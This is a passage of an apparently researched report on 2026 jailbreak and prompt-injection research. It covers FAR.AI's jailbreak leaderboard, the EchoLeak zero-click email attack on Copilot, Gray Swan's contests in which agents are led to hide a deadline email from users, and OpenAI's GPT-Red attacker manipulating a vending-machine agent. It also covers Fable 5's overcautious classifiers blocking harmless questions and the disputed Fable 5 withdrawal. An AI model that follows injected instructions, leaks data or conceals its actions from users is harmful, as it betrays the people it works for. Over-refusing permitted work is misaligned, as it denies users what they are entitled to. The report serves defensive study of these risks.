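The result is best read as a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the average cost of finding a jailbreak, if one exists. They describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but if the average cost were exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would succeed by luck for about $1,400 or less. The bound is also the same for every model and domain without a success, although the formula includes a price per attempt that differs between models. It therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

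A simpler calculation, which is only an illustration and not FAR.AI's own, shows how much room a zero leaves. Suppose that a share $p$ of all the valid combinations are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx\frac{3}{1000}=0.3\%.$$

If more than 0.3% of the combinations worked, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so Fable 5 could have passed with anywhere from zero to a few hundred thousand working jailbreaks in the pool.

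By the same reasoning, the number for Grok 4.5 is about six million, so the test clearly separates the two models. The limit of 300,000 is rough, because the draws were spread evenly over the 23 request-carrying blocks and not over all combinations. The expert's 500 attacks make a number near the limit less likely, since they worked far better than random ones on the other models and still failed here. But the formula can't include them, because they aren't a random sample. The calculation also covers only combinations of these 67 blocks, a tiny part of everything an attacker could type.

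### Attacks left out of the test

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, including AISI's automated attack on the classifiers, because these have to search against each live model. That is feasible for a few requests but not for thousands of attacks on hundreds of requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress.

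This probably affects the result. GPT-5.6 withstood all 1,500 attacks here, but AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of their own tests of the model. They did have help from OpenAI that outsiders don't get. Gleave himself estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models.

A static test also can't distinguish between models that pass it completely. The two strongest models had no universal jailbreaks, but neither did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the leaderboard can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards got better or worse between versions.

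FAR.AI uses the test as a minimum requirement, which is a better use for it. Its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* says that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds should reliably get a model to give practical help with the five kinds of harm. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails can be broken with techniques that competitors already block using methods they have described publicly. If Gleave could have only one defence, he would monitor the model's written reasoning, because a jailbroken model usually still writes openly there about the harm it is going to do.

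Through a decade of research, he mostly believed that attackers had the advantage. He now thinks defenders can win when a harmful task requires long, detailed help from a model, but he is more pessimistic about dual-use work such as programming.

The leaderboard also doesn't test harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. This matters for Fable 5, whose service blocked all 360 requests before any jailbreak was applied. Gleave says he once asked it how sake is fermented, and the service passed him to a weaker model because the question counted as biology. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

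### Google DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks vary in severity. He said the company tests for severe misuse and applies several layers of protection.

The objection has some merit. An attack counts as universal if it works on three-quarters of the requests in a domain, with every request counting equally. FAR.AI aimed for realistic harmful requests, not the worst imaginable. The outside specialists disagreed more about the technical questions on chemistry and explosives, some of which might have a legitimate use, and Gemini failed in both domains. But it also failed in cyber and in radiological and nuclear threats, where the specialists mostly agreed that the questions were harmful. Without a jailbreak, Gemini refused all but one of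 the requests, so its makers evidently considered them harmful in general.

Companies disagree about which jailbreaks are severe. Gleave describes reporting what FAR.AI considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, who said it was not on the company's roadmap. Another developer treated the same kind of result as a top priority. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, that companies listen to such reports but dispute the severity and decide alone when to act. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, proposed a common rating scale in November.

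### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to add new models to the leaderboard as they come out and to revise the standard as attacks improve. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the July results, and other testers' figures for those models use different measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, that chance is 5.7% in chemistry and 6.2% in biology, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it is 1.4% in chemistry.

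Those rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts. A 6% success rate could mean that one attack in 17 always works, or that every attack works on only a few easy requests. Only in the first case would an attacker have a universal jailbreak. However, the gap between the two companies is in the same direction as in July.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes

The leaderboard covers only closed models. FAR.AI left out open-weight models because it has not yet settled on a fair standard for them, but it plans to add them. Gleave says his team tests every leading open-weight model that comes out and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

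*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes a particularly quick case from May. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, refused every harmful request the researchers made directly, including requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three simple jailbreaks through DeepSeek's own paid service.

| Attack | Attacker's time | Requests answered |
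|---|---|---|
| Already public | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Developed by the team | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Developed by the team | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media and was made for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, but it worked on the new model unchanged. As with AISI's 10-minute result, the time doesn't include the work of inventing the jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues call these attacks low-skill, but the 45 and 150 minutes are times for professional red-teamers, and a beginner would probably take longer. This matters little in practice, because the public jailbreak works just as well. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

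Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model, did little better. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under attack, according to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026).

FAR.AI argues that misuse depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach, since anyone refused by one model can try another. By that standard, the $14,200 bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matters only for abilities that less protected models lack. To build the leaderboard, FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose safeguards are easy to break, to draft harmful requests. It then had other open-weight models rate the requests, because the closed models often refused to.

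## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads: contests and a trained attacker

The attacker in FAR.AI's tests was the person typing to the model, but in an indirect prompt injection that person is usually the victim, like the librarian who asked for a summary of cookbook reviews. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea when companies were starting to connect language models to search engines and email. Until then, researchers had assumed that anyone attacking a model would prompt it directly.

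Since the model reads a web page and the user's request as one stream of tokens, the attacker only needs to get text in front of it, which is often easy. The attacker can send the text by email or put it on a page that is likely to come up in a search. Greshake and colleagues found that when Bing Chat read a page from the browser's sidebar, it followed instructions on the page that a human visitor could not see. They also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on applications they had built around GPT-4.

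An attacker's gains depend on what the application can do. An attacker can make a search chatbot recommend a scam site or leave facts out of a summary. An attacker can also make an email assistant send private messages to a stranger, or spread the injection to other people like a computer worm. Attackers may not need to plan the details, because the models could often work them out from a stated goal. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed.

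David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of somebody who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that anyone who can inject text can use every tool the model has.

### EchoLeak

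In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. A stranger could attack a user just by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything, because Copilot scanned the user's mail in the background.

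The attack, which Aim called EchoLeak, could expose internal emails, spreadsheets and chats. It could also expose company documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found related problems in May and applied fixes on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its account on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was a very long time for such a fix, and attributed the delay partly to how new the problem was. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. The official vulnerability record, kept by GCVE (2025), lists no known exploitation, although that assessment dates from three days after publication.

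Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot, far longer than AISI's experts needed for any of their published jailbreaks. Once someone has done that work, each further attack takes about as much effort as sending an email.

Researchers have found other flaws in the same product since that repair. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records one that let attackers extract data with a specially made link. Microsoft patched that flaw in August 2026. Gruss blames the basic design, in which agents handle trusted and untrusted text in a single "thought process".

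### Two public contests

Gray Swan has run two large contests that measure how often such attacks succeed, both with support from AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later one.

| | Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Indirect injection arena, late 2025 |
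|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |

In the first contest, people attacked agents that had simulated tools and tried to make them break their rules, for example by showing one patient another patient's medical records. They succeeded with every model in every scenario. Indirect attacks worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

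Zou and colleagues define those percentages per user session, and a session presumably often included several attempts. Across all attempts, the success rate was 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is still useful, but the two kinds of attack had different scenarios, and contestants chose where to spend their time.

The later contest had a stricter definition of success, which required the agent to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a reply with no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked what the agent had done, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the reply revealed the attack.

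The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models did best. But contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Most models also faced similar numbers of attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Contestants saw the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers asked companies to turn off extra filters, and most of the models ran without a written chain of thought. But contestants could inject text only once into each conversation, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several exchanges.

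Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as shopping or home-automation software, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. The coding scenarios came from records of real work, which may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, tests with simulated tools could exaggerate the danger somewhat.

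### One attempt and many

Opus 4.5's 0.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded. Developers also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and as with jailbreaks, the two can be very different.

Suppose two agents each face 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed against each agent. Both agents fail on 5% of attempts. If all of one agent's failures are in a single scenario, it fails in 10% of scenarios. If the other agent fails five times in every scenario, it fails in 100% of them. The first agent's owner could perhaps stop using it for one kind of work, but the second agent's owner has no safe use for it.

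Contestants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or around 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, contestants would have broken Opus at least once in about 80% of scenarios. Its weaknesses were therefore concentrated in some kinds of task, just as some requests are harder to jailbreak than others.

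The attack success rate per scenario depends heavily on the number of attempts. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks in their contest and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% after ten.

An attack that has already worked once is more likely to succeed than either rate suggests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to find one that works on Opus 4.5. If the attacker then sent it to 100 people in the same situation, it might succeed against about 50 of them. The true number would probably be lower because real victims' conversations differ, but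 an attacker who tests privately can still do much better than 0.5%.

### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues also retried 2,679 successful attacks on every model they could. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the earlier contest.

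Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat good safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The contestants' skill could also partly explain why attacks transfer between models. Whoever broke Opus 4.5 was probably among the best attackers, and their attacks might have worked well on any model. Contestants could also reuse a successful attack on other models, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

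A single contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who develops an attack on one model can therefore reuse it, nearly unchanged, against many other targets.

More capable models were only slightly more robust, as in the contest data that AISI analysed. The correlation between exam scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini.

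### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

A contest gives developers thousands of attacks to train on, but a model can learn to resist those and still be vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI therefore trained a language model to keep producing new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early version, trained with reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version from July 2026.

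GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train against each other. In each round, the training software gives a defending model an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing a program. It also picks a place where outside text will enter and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a simulated secret. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises the attack after seeing the result.

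When GPT-Red submits a final version of an attack, other software checks that a real attacker could have made the change. GPT-Red may alter one search result, for example, but not the search tool itself. The defender then encounters the attack during its task.

A simplified version of the rewards is

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = v\,a, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1-a)\,c,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the attack is valid, $a$ is 1 if it achieves its goal and $c$ is 1 if the defender completes its original task. Each is 0 otherwise. Without $c$, the defender could earn full marks by refusing to read any email at all. If it resists the attack but fails at its task, neither side earns anything.

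Training both the attacker and the defender keeps the contest close enough for them to learn. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero when the model always wins or always loses. A defender that beats a fixed attacker every time has nothing more to learn from it. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, defenders trained against an improving attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

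With only one defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow type of attack that worked, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that an early version of the attacker developed for one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it was tailoring its attacks to each defender.

The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published training run devoted to safety.

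### 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the late-2025 arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's shorter account, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios.

Some of that lead came from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could try attacks on GPT-5.1 first. GPT-Red had the same access and did better still, so its training also helped. The human contestants could also test their attacks, but they divided their time among many models and scenarios.

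The comparison also covers only scenarios that people had already designed. Wallace and colleagues point out that humans may find kinds of attack, or places to attack, that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices for a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulated version. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order. A criminal would have to build the simulation first, and the reported results don't include that work.

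### Resistance to one attacker and to others

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results varied a great deal with the test.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red in the scenarios of the 2025 arena | Over 96% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 arena, replayed | 100% |
| Selected strong attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | Just over 50% to 89% |

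The most impressive figure, the 0.05% failure rate on direct injections, measures resistance only to the attacker that had helped to train the model. GPT-Red could still test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but it had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it had no chance to learn from the new defences. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested by giving the attacker that chance.

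OpenAI kept the human attacks out of training, but they were static and written for older models, so the perfect score on them is weaker evidence than it looks. The last row better shows how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. For some of these tests, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. For others, it left whole sets of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding. Between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded, although grading errors keep any model from getting a perfect score.

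There is good evidence that the training generalised to some extent. GPT-Red independently found a class of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify a speaker mostly by style. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer merely by refusing more, and found its ordinary abilities unaffected.

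However, training on more injections can leave agents easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of injections may be mostly one attack with small changes. OpenAI used many defenders partly to avoid such repetition, but it acknowledges that GPT-Red has been trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

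The success rate of attacks on Anthropic's models can depend heavily on the attacker. On the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built, a single attack on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, and even 100 attempts rarely succeeded, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of the company's system card. A year earlier, attacks from the same benchmark had succeeded against almost every model within 100 queries. But VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of browser agents without safeguards, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 5.9% of the time.

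The next model, Claude Mythos 5, also had mixed results. Anthropic reports that it had the best score yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark but ranked between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of coding and computer use. Someone choosing a coding agent by the benchmark score alone would therefore pick the wrong model.

Few outsiders have published detailed tests of the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says had not been broken in any other known benchmark. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its results are still evidence against any claim that current models are immune.

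Gray Swan has repeated its arena several times in 2026, most recently in August. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes another three-week contest with large prizes. The contest targets agents in the software that customers use, so it should show more about deployed products than either 2025 contest could.

### What developers report now

OpenAI updated its figures for GPT-5.6 on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks on the model's three versions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's rate was about 75 times its failure rate on direct attacks. The percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests and don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use.

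The next generation still resists direct attacks better than indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. At that rate, an agent would follow about 29 of 1,000 equally strong indirect attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but on a different OpenAI test, so its score doesn't show that it is safer than Sol.

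A product's other safeguards can make attacks on a model much less likely to succeed. In Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against the model alone and 0.5% of the time with safeguards on. With safeguards on and the chain of thought off, none succeeded in 129 test environments. Thinking first seems to have made Opus 4.8 slightly easier to attack, but in the arena, transferred attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded less often with thinking (30%) than without (35%).

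Companies also disclose different test results. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic published both success rates for increasing numbers of attempts and results with safeguards on and off. OpenAI has since published its estimate for 15 attempts on GPT-6 Astra, which is more useful than a single-attempt rate to anyone facing a persistent attacker.

These figures are consistent with the NCSC's view that prompt injection may never go away completely. David C warns buyers against any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. For other systems, he recommends ordinary software limits on what an agent can do, so that a successful injection causes less damage. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which became rare only after a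 decade of breaches led developers to build websites differently.

He also recommends logging an agent's failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the early failures may give a warning. Logging should help against people who experiment on the live system, but less against an attacker who practises on a copy, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine.

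## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because of one reported jailbreak. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure jailbreak severity.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming and that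 nobody objected.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, it gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was.

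The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, and Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 pm. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

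On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report.

### What the technique obtained

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the report. Amazon's researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, mentions only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and presents the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws.

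Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique couldn't, because a method that gets easy vulnerabilities out of a very capable model might also get hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models and involved only routine defensive work. The exploit code is hard to describe as routine defensive work, since Anthropic lists automatically generating exploits among the things Fable 5 should block.

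Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents.

### The government's account

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. He denied any link with the earlier dispute over Anthropic's Pentagon contract. According to Nolan, officials told Politico that the order was a last resort.

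A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. The source believed the order would never have happened if the company had tried to fix the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An administration official said other models on the market were not national security threats, because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set.

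That last point is a partial reply to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If the underlying model is much more dangerous than its rivals, a gap in its safeguards could matter more than the same gap in theirs, even if the outputs found so far are identical. But the argument holds only if the gap was wide enough to give users access to the dangerous abilities, and nobody has published evidence that it was.

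Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company.

Anthropic argued that government recalls of models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out the irony that, after months of warning how dangerous Mythos-class models were, Anthropic had to defend itself by arguing that models already on the market could do the same things.

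A month later, AISI published the universal cyber jailbreaks it had found in GPT-5.6. In a news report for Fortune, Kahn (2026) judged them at least as severe as the ones that led to the order against Fable 5.

### A disputed bypass

Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, and an independent researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, however, calls Pliny's jailbreak "alleged".

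Anthropic said on 30 June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. It defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, but doesn't set a percentage. Fable 5 later withstood every static attack in FAR.AI's comparison of four models, which is evidence against an easy universal jailbreak but not against a narrow one.

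Schneier and Anthropic may mostly agree on the facts. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone can bypass them without getting anything dangerous.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. *Prohibited* uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual use* includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. *Low-risk dual use* includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. *Benign* use covers work such as debugging and installing security updates.

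Fable 5's classifiers should block the first two groups. They also deliberately block a large part of the third and, by mistake, some of the fourth. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows what the margin does. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier blocks everything above a threshold $t$, then

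$$\text{harmless requests blocked}=1-\Phi(t),\qquad \text{harmful requests missed}=\Phi(t-4),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose a weak jailbreak disguises harmful requests well enough to lower their scores by 1.5.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Missed with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.13% | 6.7% |

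Lowering the threshold cuts the jailbreak's success rate from nearly one in three harmful requests to about one in 15, but causes seven times as many false alarms. A stronger disguise would get past the lower threshold too, so the margin protects mainly against small failures.

Besides narrow and universal jailbreaks, Anthropic recognises minor ones. These let through requests that fall inside the margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it, where cases are ambiguous. Anthropic classes Amazon's technique as minor. To an outsider, though, even a minor jailbreak looks like a model doing something its maker said it would refuse.

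Users notice the margin when the model refuses their requests. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. But the rate varies widely by subject. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards must therefore have blocked roughly 40% of the questions. The classifier also switched the Resilient Cyber article's author to Opus 4.8 while he was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

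The classifier that Anthropic added in June made this worse. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% applies only to the technique in the report, and doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a reworked version. Anthropic says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had found inadequate. Anthropic has since narrowed the margin for biology, where it had been blocking too many harmless questions.

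### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 30 June Anthropic proposed that the industry agree on a way to rate jailbreaks, and a few days later it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the scale with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
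|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Available tools do as well | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
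| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The total determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If we call the four scores $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$, in the order of the table, the rule is

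$$L_0=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } G=0,\\ f(G+B+W+D) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad L\ge L_0,$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level, $L_0$ is the provisional level and $L$ the final one.

The inequality means raters can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because a narrow or unreliable technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A fixed minimum makes it harder for a company to downgrade an embarrassing result after the scoring. But it doesn't constrain the scoring itself, and a rater who gives zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0.

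*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a database attack that common tutorials already teach is rated CJS-0.

### The same output at different dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it, and the rating is CJS-0.

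By this rule, Amazon's technique would presumably also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. Changing the baseline makes sense if the aim is to measure added danger, but it also means that a company's rating can improve without any work on its safeguards. When a rival releases a capable model that is easy to jailbreak, every jailbreak that gives the same help gets a lower severity rating.

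### Where effort enters

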